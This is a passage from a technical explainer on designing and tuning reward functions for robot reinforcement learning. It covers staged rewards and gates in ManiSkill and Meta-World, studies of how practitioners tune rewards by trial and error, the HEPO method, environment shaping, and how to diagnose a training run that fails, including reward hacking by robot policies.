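The designer must also decide when to clear a flag, such as one recording that the arm has grasped the cube. If the flag stays on after the arm drops the cube, the arm can earn reward for moving to the shelf without it. If the flag resets and the next grasp earns another bonus, the arm can collect bonuses by repeatedly picking up and dropping the cube, much as the simulated bicycle earned reward by riding in circles.

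Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a single robot arm, has used both approaches. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025) describes how the benchmark's original reward led the arm through a fixed sequence for carrying an object past a wall. The gripper moved above the object, went down and closed. It then rose high enough to clear any wall, moved above the goal and went down again. The code had to record that the gripper had closed, to keep it closed during the later steps.

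The developers wrote this reward for one task and adapted it to the others by removing steps. It worked reasonably well for some, but for others no amount of training produced a policy with a high success rate.

The second version has 50 mostly separate rewards, none of which depends on past states or hidden variables. They were also meant to avoid movements that came from the reward rather than the task, such as rising to avoid an obstacle. The rewards include information about important intermediate states, such as whether the gripper is holding the object, but no explicit information about time. Time could be left out because physics already imposes most of the order in these tasks, but this would not have worked for the barcode scanner.

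A designer can also try to set the order through weights alone. Nagpal, Krishnan and Yu (2020), in *Reward Engineering for Object Pick and Place Training*, wanted an arm to move along one axis at a time. They gave a constant penalty for each axis on which the gripper was away from the goal: 5 for $x$, 2.5 for $y$ and 1 for $z$. The arm did line up on $x$ first, after about 12 frames instead of about 20 with the other rewards. The evidence for the rest of the order is weak, because the paper puts $y$ before $z$ in one passage and $z$ before $y$ in another. This reward was also the slowest of the four they tried, converging after about 700 rounds of training, compared with 400 for the fastest.

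### What happens at a gate

A gate makes the reward jump at its threshold. In ManiSkill's source code for *PushCube*, where an arm pushes a cube across a table, the reward terms for moving the cube apply only while the gripper is within 1 cm of a point just behind the cube. At the start of the push, the reward jumps from about 0.95 to 1.43 as the gripper crosses that threshold, and the extra reward disappears if the gripper slips back to 11 mm. Just before the cube enters the goal area, the same slip lowers the reward by about 1.08 per step, more than twice as much.

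Such jumps make learning harder because the neural network that estimates future reward has to represent a sudden change. They also sharply reduce the reward for some useful mistakes. In the shelf reward, an arm that drops the cube just over the shelf's edge goes from nearly 5 per step to less than 1. If the arm has picked the cube up badly, the only way to improve the grip may be to put the cube down, lose that reward for a while and start again, so a policy that avoids such losses will keep the bad grip.

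Some staged rewards can fall when the robot moves to the next stage. Mu and colleagues reprint the reward that ManiSkill's developers wrote for opening a cabinet door. Until the door is open far enough, the robot earns up to 1.5 per step for the speed at which it is opening. After that the door should be still, so the code drops the speed term and penalises movement. Without an adjustment, a robot swinging the door quickly would lose 1.5 just as it reached the goal. The developers compensated by adding 1.5 to the next stage's reward, and explained in a comment that this was for a smooth transition.

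Meta-World's second version uses a softer kind of gate. Each condition gets a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the robot has satisfied it, and the code combines conditions with the Hamacher product, a smooth version of "and":

$$H(a,b) = \frac{ab}{a+b-ab}$$

Two half-satisfied conditions give 0.33. If $a$ is 1, the result is $b$, so a condition that the robot has already satisfied no longer affects the reward. The result rises gradually, without jumps, as either condition improves. McLean and colleagues report that the developers could add conditions to a task's reward until a standard algorithm learned the task, and that the algorithm eventually succeeded about 90% of the time on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. This is still trial and error, but each trial starts from a common structure. Meta-World's documentation offers both versions of the reward, so anyone comparing two results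 has to check which version each one is based on.

### The contents of benchmark rewards

ManiSkill's reward code is public, so anyone can count what goes into a staged reward as tasks become harder. Its tasks include *PushCube* and *StackCube*. In *PickCube*, an arm carries a cube to a point in the air and holds still. In *PegInsertionSide*, the arm picks up a peg and pushes it into a hole that leaves 3 mm of clearance on each side. In *TwoRobotStackCube*, one arm moves a cube to a target while another stacks a second cube on top.

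The table gives the number of separate terms, gates between stages and numerical constants in each reward. The gate count excludes the final test for success. Constants are any numbers that set a weight, level, length scale, offset or threshold, except object sizes and the thresholds in the success test.

| Task | Time limit in steps | Terms | Gates | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushCube | 50 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
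| PickCube | 50 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| StackCube | 50 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| PegInsertionSide | 100 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| TwoRobotStackCube | 100 | 9 | 3 | 16 |

The numbers generally rise with difficulty, but not steadily. *PickCube* has more stages than *PushCube* but fewer constants, because its gates use yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the arm is holding the cube. The peg task has no more terms than *PickCube* but almost three times as many constants. Most of the extra constants are for alignment, such as how far along the peg the gripper should aim and how straight the peg must be before the insertion term switches on.

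The code also contains decisions that would be hard to guess from a description of the task. In the description of *TwoRobotStackCube*, one robot picks up the green cube, but the reward is for moving that robot's gripper to a point beside the cube, from which it can push. One of the nine terms rewards the other arm for holding its cube, but only in a stage that applies when the arm is already holding it, so the term always adds 0.5 and has no effect on behaviour. In the peg task, a comment describes the first stage as aligning the gripper with the peg. No term rewards that alignment, although a grasp more than 20 degrees out of line doesn't count.

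The number of constants in a reward is a poor guide to how long they took to choose. Mu and colleagues report that ManiSkill's developers spent more than a month on the cabinet door reward, which has over 100 lines of code and more than 20 adjustable numbers, between one and four for each term. The month is a rough figure, because they don't say how many people worked on the reward or whether those people did anything else in that time. They were also presenting a method meant to replace such rewards, so they had a reason to pick a laborious example. The code does look as if it was revised repeatedly, and one developer left a note asking whether a lower limit of zero was "problematic".

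Some tasks have no shaped reward. *StackPyramid* requires an arm to put two cubes side by side and balance a third on top of them within 250 steps. ManiSkill's code for it offers only a sparse reward or none. The code contains no explanation for this, and the developers may have had other priorities. Lee and colleagues assert that designing rewards by hand becomes impractical as tasks grow longer and more complex, but they use this claim to motivate their automated method and don't measure how the work grows.

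### How the number of settings grows

Each new stage usually brings at least two numbers to choose, a weight (or level) and a length scale. If a designer wants to try three values of each, one stage has $3 \times 3 = 9$ combinations. For $n$ stages, the number of combinations is

$$(3^2)^n = 9^n$$

Two stages have 81 combinations, four have 6,561, and the five-stage shelf reward would have 59,049. At about 11 hours per candidate on a physical arm, testing all the four-stage combinations would take more than eight years.

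These figures give the size of a naive grid, in which the designer tests every combination. They don't measure actual effort, and in practice designers can test fewer combinations in several ways.

Normalising the reward terms lets the designer add another stage at the next level without rebalancing the earlier ones. In the table of levels for the shelf task, every term varies by at most 1 within its stage, and the stages are 2 apart.

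Reusing a template also reduces the tuning needed. The five ManiSkill rewards in the table contain 15 terms based on distance, and 13 of them use the same length scale, a factor of 5 inside the hyperbolic tangent, so the designers evidently didn't search for a new value each time. With the length scales fixed, a four-stage grid shrinks from 6,561 combinations to 81. ManiSkill's library of common reward functions includes one that returns 1 when a quantity is within chosen limits and a smaller number outside them, though the designer still has to choose the limits and how quickly the value falls.

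Some settings hardly need tuning. Mu and colleagues tried counting an object as in place when it was within 2.5, 5 or 10 cm of its target, and training was about equally efficient at all three distances. They used learned reward terms within each stage, so a hand-written reward might be more sensitive to this setting.

Tuning one stage at a time reduces the number of combinations the most. If the designer settles the reaching term before starting on the grasp, and continues this way, four stages need 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 36 combinations. This assumes that earlier stages don't need retuning, but the grasp in the brick-stacking study was unsuitable and did need it. Even if the designer has to retune the previous stage after adding each new one, the total is only 63.

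A small grid search can also miss the right value. When Nagpal and colleagues penalised an arm in proportion to its distance from the goal on each axis, their first penalties were too weak, and they got the best results after making them ten times larger. They had to make the constant penalties, which were meant to move the arm along one axis at a time, ten times smaller because the arm had stopped moving vertically. Trying half, one and two times the original value would have missed the better setting in both cases.

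## Tuning the reward by trial and error

After choosing the terms and stages of a reward, the designer still has to set the numbers in it, usually through the same loop of training, watching and revising. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The eight self-driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had started with a weighted sum of terms and adjusted it by hand until they were satisfied with the learned policy.

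### One round of tuning

A weight doesn't show how much its term contributes to the return, so it helps to log each term separately. Take the reaching task with the wide exponential ($\sigma$ = 25 cm) as the distance term. Add an effort penalty of 0.5 times the sum of the squares of the four action numbers, each of which lies between −1 and 1. The gripper starts 30 cm from the cube and can move 2 cm per step. Over 50 steps, without discounting, the terms add up as follows:

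| Behaviour | Distance term | Effort penalty | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions, staying about 30 cm away | 15.1 | −33.3 | −18.3 |
| Standing still | 15.1 | 0 | 15.1 |
| Going straight to the cube and stopping | 44.1 | −7.5 | 36.6 |

Reaching the cube gives by far the highest return. But an untrained policy acts at random, and the easiest way to raise its return is to move less, so the arm may well freeze before it has learned where the cube is. If the penalty were a tenth as large, freezing would reduce the total penalty by only 3.3, while going to the cube would return 28 more than freezing.

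In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated human arm with 26 muscles to press buttons, point at targets and follow a moving sphere. When the reward penalized effort too heavily, one version of the arm didn't move at all, and another rose but never bent.

One recommended method is to adjust the reward in a fixed order, with each change responding to a problem the designer can see. The designer starts with a distance term and a success bonus, then raises the bonus if the arm reaches the target but doesn't finish the task, or lowers it if training takes too long. The designer adds an effort penalty only if the movement is unstable, for example if the arm trembles, then weakens the penalty if the arm stops approaching the target or strengthens it if the trembling continues.

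Watching the robot matters because its success rate doesn't show why it fails. Without a bonus, the simulated arm went to the correct button and touched it from the side without pressing it. In a typing task, it sometimes tried to press the keys from below. Both count as failures, like random flailing, but a video shows that the arm has already learned to aim.

The designer also has to repeat each training run with different random seeds, the numbers that set the policy's starting point and the chance events in training. Suppose reward A produces a working policy in 60% of runs and reward B in 80%. After one run of each, B looks better 32% of the time and A looks better 12% of the time. The rest of the time they tie. With five runs of each, B looks better 64% of the time and A 14%. A designer who does only a few runs of each will therefore sometimes keep the worse reward.

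### What a campaign costs

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a designer tests a first guess at the reward and nine revisions, with three seeds each, for a total of 30 runs. The three seeds run in parallel, but each revision must wait for the previous result. The training times in the top two rows come from Booth and colleagues' gridworld, described below, and Selder and colleagues' arm. The last row assumes two weeks per policy, because Park and colleagues report that some leading methods for training robots in simulation take weeks.

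| Task | Time per run | Computing time for 30 runs | Waiting time for ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, neural network policy | 3–11 minutes | 1.5–5.5 hours | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| Simulated arm with muscles | 12–72 hours | 15–90 days | 5–30 days |
| Slow robot training | 2 weeks | 60 weeks | 20 weeks |

If watching the videos and editing the reward takes half an hour per round, the designer does five hours of work over ten rounds in every row. Automation can reduce this work. In *ENPIRE* (2026), people supply a few minutes of examples and a list of requirements, and a coding agent then writes the reward. Training a policy on that reward still takes as long, though, and someone who has to wait three days for each result will probably settle for fewer than ten rounds.

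### Thirty experts and a gridworld

Booth and colleagues tested how well people tune a reward by trial and error, using a task adapted from a gridworld that Singh and colleagues used. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it ate on the step before, and it can't eat while thirsty. At each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. The reward has one value for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

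The 30 participants had done research with reinforcement learning or taken an in-depth class on it. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

The researchers checked each submitted reward by computing its best policy without a learning algorithm. They measured how long that policy kept the agent fed and compared this with the result for a sparse reward, which gave 1 for each fed step and 0 otherwise. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 16 of the 30 participants (53%) had submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts.

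Almost all the participants (97%) added shaping to the reward, though none of them needed to. Every algorithm they could choose was able to learn from the sparse reward, which encodes the task perfectly.

The researchers took notes as participants thought aloud, and found one main cause of the invalid rewards. Most participants (83%) had scored each state by how good they judged it to be. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.35 for being fed but thirsty. Although this ranking looks reasonable, using these numbers as the reward makes standing at the water and drinking forever the best policy.

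Adding up the rewards shows why. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, food and water are nine steps apart. Suppose the agent walks from the water to the food without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps (the average time before thirst returns) and walks back thirsty. It earns roughly

$$9(0.3) + 10(1) + 9(-1) = 3.7$$

over 28 steps. If it stays at the water instead, and is thirsty a tenth of the time, it earns about 0.17 per step, or 4.8 over the same period. The participant had ranked eating above drinking, but the agent has to pay for the thirsty walk back as well.

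Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards accumulating. One of them warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, then submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. This is the same mistake as rewarding a robot arm too much for gripping a cube it should be lifting.

### Rewards that fit one algorithm

A reward can also encode the task correctly and still work only with the algorithm or settings used to tune it. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had an earlier reward that clearly beat the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, the agent stayed fed for about 138,000 steps over the whole of training with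 the discarded reward, and for about 1,000 with the final one.

The count of 15 is probably too high. An earlier reward had to win by only 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, an average of four steps per 200-step episode, and it could do so with any of three algorithms. The test also replaced each participant's own algorithm and settings with standard ones, so it doesn't show that the final reward was the better choice for that participant.

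The computer experiments give stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training. They then changed the discount factor and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

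| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor from 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |

A tau of 0.07 means that a reward that beats another at a discount factor of 0.99 has only about a 53% chance of beating it at 0.8. The rankings of 107 rewards that the participants wrote changed almost as much between algorithms. Only one of six pairs of algorithms had a tau above 0.2.

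Ordinary factors explain part of this disorder. A discount factor of 0.5 reduces the value of food nine steps away to about 0.2% of its full value, so it changes the task itself as well as how the agent learns. Each score was also an average of only ten runs, and chance can easily reorder rewards that perform about equally well. But the largest differences held up when the researchers ran the experiments again. Over 1,000 new runs, one reward kept the agent fed for about 94,000 steps at a discount factor of 0.8 and for about 13,000 at 0.99.

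Overfitting makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the reward favours the algorithm the designer used while tuning it. Knox and colleagues suspect that training time causes a similar problem. Designers usually judge candidate rewards after short runs, then train with the chosen one for much longer without having tested it at that length. Knox and colleagues consider trial and error appropriate for a separate shaping term, or when watching the robot has changed the designer's view of what the task is. Booth and colleagues likewise recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the task and one that the designer can tune for learning.

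The study used one gridworld and one-hour sessions, and 29 of the 30 participants were students, seven of them undergraduates. An engineer with a month and videos of a real robot might catch a failure like the agent that never leaves the water, but would also have far more than four numbers to set. The study didn't test how error rates change as a task gains sub-goals.

### How exact the weights must be

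If a reward works only within a narrow range of weights, tuning it will take many runs. Selder and colleagues measured those ranges by training 517 policies with different combinations of three terms: a success bonus, a distance term and an effort penalty. In the button and pointing tasks, leaving out the bonus or the distance term kept the success rate below 25%. With both terms and no effort penalty, the arm succeeded almost every time.

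The exact weights then mattered surprisingly little. In the button task without an effort penalty, every bonus weight they tried from 0.5 to 100 gave 100% success, though larger weights slowed learning, from 12 million training steps at a weight of 8 to 24 million at 100. Changing the distance weight by a factor of 100 also made hardly any difference. The weight of the effort penalty mattered more. For three of the four formulas they tried, weights above 10 stopped the arm from doing the task.

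The best weight for a reward term also depends on how often the robot receives it. In the tracking task, the arm received the bonus at every step it spent inside the target. Weights between 0.125 and 1 worked well, but a weight of 8 made tracking worse, so the weight that suited the button task was too large for tracking.

These results are compatible with the scrambled rankings in the gridworld because the two experiments tested different things. Booth and colleagues ranked thousands of rewards, many of them poor, and changed the algorithm's settings, while Selder and colleagues kept the algorithm fixed and mostly varied one weight at a time around a combination that already worked. Selder and colleagues' finding suggests that a designer with the right reward terms has a good chance of guessing usable weights, at least for tasks like theirs, but it doesn't show that those weights would still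 work with a different algorithm.

The researchers also tested their advice on a two-stage task, in which the arm had to reach a joystick and then use it to park a toy car. A distance term for each stage and a small bonus for parking gave 100% success, and an extra bonus for touching the joystick only made the car slightly faster. So adding a second stage doesn't necessarily require a new round of tuning. This was a single task, though, and they had already trained more than 450 policies with these terms.

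### Replacing a weight with a constraint

Designers often tune a weight that balances the task reward against the shaped terms. Let $J(\pi)$ be policy $\pi$'s return from the task reward and $H(\pi)$ its return from the shaped terms. Designers usually maximise $J(\pi) + \lambda H(\pi)$ and try different values of $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is too large, the policy collects shaping reward at the expense of the task.

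Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2024), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, let the algorithm adjust this balance during training. Their method, HEPO, also trains a second policy, $\pi_H$, on the shaped terms alone, and requires the main policy to do at least as well on the task:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) + H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_H)$$

The main policy trains on the reward $(1+\alpha)\,r + h$, where $r$ is the task reward and $h$ the shaped reward at each step. The algorithm starts $\alpha$ at zero, raises it whenever the main policy does worse than $\pi_H$ on the task, and lowers it when the main policy does better, though never below zero. At $\alpha = 4$, the task reward counts five times as much as it did at the start. Each policy collects half the training data and both learn from all of it, so training $\pi_H$ needs no extra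 simulation.

The researchers tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks, using the shaped rewards that came with them. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is a policy trained on the shaped reward alone, HEPO scored 1.13, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the runs. Adding the two rewards with $\lambda = 1$ scored 0.84. The comparison is a little unfair to this fixed sum, because they chose $\lambda$ from trials on three tasks and used it for all 29. On those three tasks, the fixed sum was sensitive to $\lambda$, while HEPO did well over a wide range.

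A potential-based version of the same shaped rewards scored only 0.02. Potential-based shaping provably preserves the optimal policy, but a run with limited training may not reach it. The researchers also used each shaped reward directly as the potential, although its designers hadn't written it to estimate future return.

A further test used rewards written in a hurry. Twelve graduate students each had a short time to design and revise a reward for an arm that opens a cabinet. The researchers then trained policies on the 12 final versions, using both HEPO and PPO, a standard algorithm. On the same scale, where 1 now stands for the benchmark's own carefully engineered reward, the results were:

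| Students' rewards | Score with PPO | Score with HEPO |
|---|---|---|
| Five best | 1.49–1.62 | 2.09–2.16 |
| Next three | 0.30–0.66 | 0.96–2.01 |
| Last four | 0 | 0–0.07 |

Five of the 12 students wrote rewards that beat the benchmark's own with ordinary PPO, which suggests that a good shaped reward does not always take an expert a long time to design. However, the students had an existing reward to edit, and the benchmark's developers may have wanted other qualities besides a high task score, such as smooth movement. Another four students wrote rewards from which PPO learned nothing. Two of those had the wrong sign on the distance term, so the arm earned reward for moving away from the cabinet.

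HEPO couldn't fix those two. It did help with badly scaled terms. For one reward with a much weaker movement penalty than the benchmark's, it raised the score from 0.30 to 1.68. Lee, Hong and Agrawal expect the method to save designers time, but they didn't measure how long designers spent. The method also needs a task reward that the simulator can calculate, and it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy.

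### Tuning everything around the reward

Besides the reward, engineers adjust the robot's inputs, its motor commands, its practice goals and how episodes start and end. Park and colleagues call the whole job *environment shaping* and argue that researchers have focused too much on automating the reward.

Researchers tested how much each choice matters in three benchmark tasks: a robot hand turning an object, a humanoid running, and a four-legged robot following speed commands. They replaced one hand-made choice at a time with a plain default, retrained, and scored every policy in an environment without shaping. Higher scores are better, and each task has its own scale.

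| Choice removed | Hand | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Motor command design | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Selected sensor inputs | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Early ending of episodes | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Varied starting states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Varied goals | 141,155 | not tested | −2,516 |

The humanoid kept more than two thirds of its score without the shaped reward, but lost almost all of it without the engineers' choice of sensor inputs or motor commands. An engineer who blamed the reward for a failing humanoid could easily spend weeks working on the wrong part of the setup. The robot hand did far better when it practised only one goal, probably because the test also used only one.

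The choices also depend on each other. Park and colleagues simulated an engineer who improves one kind of choice at a time and can always try the benchmark's own version. In all three tasks, this engineer could get stuck with a poor design that no single change would improve. Improving it took at least two simultaneous changes, and in some cases four. For example, new sensor readings may help only if the arm also takes a different kind of command. An engineer who tests each change alone, which makes the results easier to interpret, will reject both. An automated search using GPT-4 had the same difficulty. It matched the human design when it designed only the reward, scoring 0.99 against 0.97, but scored 0.20 when it had to design the reward and the sensor inputs together.

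These experiments show how much performance depends on the environment's design. They don't show how many hours the engineers spent on each part, so the claim that shaping is the main bottleneck still rests on the researchers' experience and on examples.

### Counting the revisions

Direct records of this work are rare, as *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025), a smaller forerunner of the simulated-arm study, also notes.

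Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, counted revisions to a reward. They asked 11 practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates to set the reward's eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The participants saw 15 pairs of video clips, with an expert's preferred clip marked in each pair. After each change, they saw the return each clip would earn under the new weights. Six participants also saw a single score for how well the returns agreed with the expert's choices.

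The five participants without the score revised their weights 50 times on average, and the six with it 44 times. Four of the final rewards from the group without the score produced policies that never landed on the pad. That group's average success rate was 20%, compared with 63% for the group with the score. More revisions didn't reliably help. One participant got a perfect success rate after five revisions, while another made 79 and ended with a reward that gave 20 points for crashing. Two participants had the wrong sign on the distance term, a mistake also found in two of the students' cabinet rewards.

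Nobody trained a policy between these revisions because it would have taken too long. At 12 hours each, retraining for 50 revisions would take 25 days for a single seed. If the participants had retrained after each revision, they would probably have made fewer and might have noticed the crashes. The score was an imperfect substitute for training, since a policy trained on a reward that scored 0.68 never landed the craft on the pad, while one trained on a reward that scored 0.64 did so 99% of the time.

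An earlier study, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), timed a smaller part of the job by having 11 practitioners choose between pairs of finished rewards for the food-and-water gridworld. Without help, they averaged about 11 minutes per set of choices and picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. Six of the 11 did no better than guessing. With an agreement score to help them, they picked the better reward 93% of the time and averaged under six minutes. The difference in time wasn't statistically significant, and the timings excluded the work of ranking the example behaviours the score relies on.

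A brief literature search found no study relating designer hours or reward revisions to task complexity in robot tasks. The closest comparison comes from an unplanned change in the gridworld study. Booth and colleagues' first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four one. Four of the 12 wrote a reward that was valid in every layout, compared with ten of the 18. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance, and the larger grid made the walks longer but didn't add a sub-goal.

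## Finding out why training has failed within its budget

A run fails to train if the task metric is still near zero when the budget ends, regardless of the return. In the shelf task, the cube almost never ends up on the shelf. The designer should choose a threshold beforehand, such as 5%, and run enough test episodes to tell whether the success rate is below it. An arm with a true success rate of 10% fails 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. After 100 failures in a row, the true rate is very probably below 3%.

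Slow learning looks similar at first, but by the end of the budget the success rate is above zero and still rising. If it has reached 15% by then, a longer run will probably help.

Some rewards train a working policy with one random seed and fail with another. If a reward works in one run out of five, three runs will all fail about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), so a designer who tries three seeds could easily mistake an unreliable reward for a useless one.

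Reward hacking and failure to train can occur together or separately. The arm that clutches its cube on the table has hacked the reward and failed to train. The arm that slams the cube onto the shelf has only hacked the reward, and an arm that still twitches after millions of steps has failed to train without hacking the reward.

### Scoring a successful attempt

The easiest test of a reward requires no training. The designer gets the robot to do the task by other means, such as a hand-written script or a person steering the arm, and compares the return from that attempt with the learned policy's return, using the same starting positions, time limit and discount factor. If the failed policy has the higher return, the reward scores failure above success, and a better learning algorithm would make the robot fail more consistently. If the successful attempt has the higher return, the problem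 is in the learning.

Watching the robot can't show why training failed. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) demonstrates this with a five-by-five gridworld, where an agent starts in one corner and should walk to the opposite one, eight steps away, for a reward of 10. Each earlier step gives a reward of −0.1, the discount factor is 0.95, and two pits, each four steps from the start, end the episode. Jueng replaced the usual penalty for entering a pit with a reward of 5 and then of 20. With each reward, the agent learned to walk into a pit in all ten runs.

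| Reward for a pit | Return for walking to a pit | Return for walking to the goal | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 6.4 | The agent kept ending episodes in a pit before it could learn about the goal |
| 20 | 16.9 | 6.4 | The reward made the pit the best choice |

The pit becomes the better choice once its reward exceeds about 7.8. Jueng admits initially mistaking the case with a reward of 5 for reward hacking.

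The discount factor can reverse the result. If it were 0.5 instead of 0.95, the goal would be worth −0.12 and a pit with a reward of 5 would be worth 0.45, so the agent would be right to choose the pit.

In a gridworld, a computer can work out the best possible policy exactly. On a robot, the designer has to use a scripted success instead, and the script may be clumsy. A slow, jerky script can earn less reward than a failed policy even if a smooth one would earn more, so the designer should try to improve the script before blaming the reward. If the script earns more than the learned policy, the learned policy isn't the best one under that reward, but some unwanted behaviour might still earn more than the script.

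### A worked example

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the shelf task has 150 steps per episode and a discount factor of 0.99. At each step, the reward includes up to 1 for having the gripper near the cube, up to 1 for the cube's progress towards the shelf, and 2 if the cube is on the shelf and free of the gripper. To prevent damage, the designer also subtracts 2 at every step when the fingers press on something.

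After training, the success rate is zero. The arm moves to the cube in 30 steps, then hovers beside it without touching it. The designer writes a script that reaches the cube equally fast, carries it for 80 steps, lets go and leaves the open gripper beside it. The discounted totals, counting each term at a constant average value within each phase, are:

| Term | Scripted success | Learned policy |
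|---|---|---|
| Gripper near the cube | 64.8 | 62.2 |
| Cube's progress | 31.4 | 0 |
| Cube released on the shelf | 21.9 | 0 |
| Finger pressure | −81.7 | 0 |
| Return | 36.4 | 62.2 |

The failed policy, which hovers, scores higher than one that carries the cube, so the reward is wrong. The separate totals for each reward term show that this is because carrying the cube incurs 81.7 in pressure penalties. Hovering will keep scoring higher until the penalty is reduced to below about 1.4 per step.

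The designer lowers it to 0.2. The script's return rises to 110.0, well above 62.2, but after retraining the arm still hovers. The reward now ranks success above failure, so the designer scores a partial attempt, in which the arm grasps the cube and holds it on the table until time runs out. This earns 54.5, less than hovering. At each step, the grasp earns 0.05 more than hovering does because the gripper is slightly closer, but loses 0.2 because the fingers are pressing.

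The arm is in a local optimum. To get from 62.2 to 110.0, it has to pass through behaviour that earns less reward than its current behaviour. The designer could add a grasping term of more than 0.15 per step, or leave out the pressure penalty until the arm can carry the cube.

Scoring these attempts takes a few hundred simulator steps, while another training run takes millions. Scoring would also have immediately revealed the distance terms with the wrong sign in the students' cabinet rewards.

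### Checking what the robot did during training

Once a reward has passed this test, the designer can search the training log for the best episodes. If none comes close to the script's return, the robot has not explored enough. If some do but the final policy doesn't repeat them, the robot found the right behaviour but the algorithm failed to learn it. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) made this comparison across several environments and algorithms and found that the best experience was two to three times better than the learned policy, a gap that more exploration alone would not close.

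*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction to the field, recommends several checks before changing the algorithm, including whether a random policy ever receives a positive reward and whether the reward arrives within the *effective horizon*. This horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, beyond which discounting removes most of the reward's value. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 100 steps, or four seconds for an arm that acts 25 times a second. With 0.8, it is only five steps.

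The robot may also not be carrying out the policy's commands. A safety filter or a limit on joint speed can turn many commands into the same small movement. The policy's outputs then look varied in the log while the arm hardly explores, so the designer should record both the command and the movement the robot attempted.

### Causes and their signs

If the log records each reward term separately, it can narrow down the cause further:

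| Cause | What the logs show | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Flat signal far from the goal | The distance term hardly differs between episodes, and the robot never gets close | Widen the distance function or start some episodes nearer the goal |
| An early term saturates | That term reaches its maximum and stays there, while later terms stay at zero | Reward the first small step of the next stage, and check that it earns more than waiting |
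| A penalty teaches the robot to stay still | The penalty shrinks early in training, and so does the robot's movement | Reduce the penalty or introduce it later |
| One term swamps the rest | Nearly all the variation in return comes from one term | Rescale the terms to similar ranges |
| Unsuitable algorithm or setting | Good episodes occur but the policy loses them, or the algorithm's estimates of future reward grow far beyond any return the robot has earned | Test the same code on an easy task, then vary its settings |
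| Too few steps | The success rate or a later term is still rising at the end | Continue training |

The same failure pattern can have several causes. An arm may hover beside the cube because the reaching term has saturated, because the reward includes a penalty for touching the cube, or because the arm has had too little practice at closing its gripper. Scoring partial attempts, as in the worked example, helps to tell these causes apart.

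*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) turned some of these signs into automatic warnings, mainly for grid puzzles in which an agent must, for example, find a key and open a door. If the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the program warns that the agent may be collecting shaping reward without finishing the task. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. A third rule applies only if the success rate has stopped improving after more than 1,000 episodes, so it could never be triggered in the usual 500-episode trial runs.

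The warnings can be misleading. Wang and colleagues report false alarms from the first rule and say that a warning from it doesn't prove reward hacking. In simulated running tasks, which have no yes-or-no measure of success, the success-based rules made the revised rewards worse. The thresholds also depend on the reward's scale. In the shelf example, even the hovering arm averages far more than 0.5 per episode, so a designer would have to choose new thresholds.

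### Introducing penalties later

A penalty that is right once the robot is trained may stop it from learning the task. A *reward curriculum* leaves such penalties out at first and adds them once the robot has made progress.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2025), Freitag, Ceder and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden tested this on rewards with strong local optima. They used 15 simulated control tasks, to which they added a penalty for large commands, and a mobile robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They trained two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, either on the full reward throughout or on the task reward alone until the policy had settled and the full reward after that.

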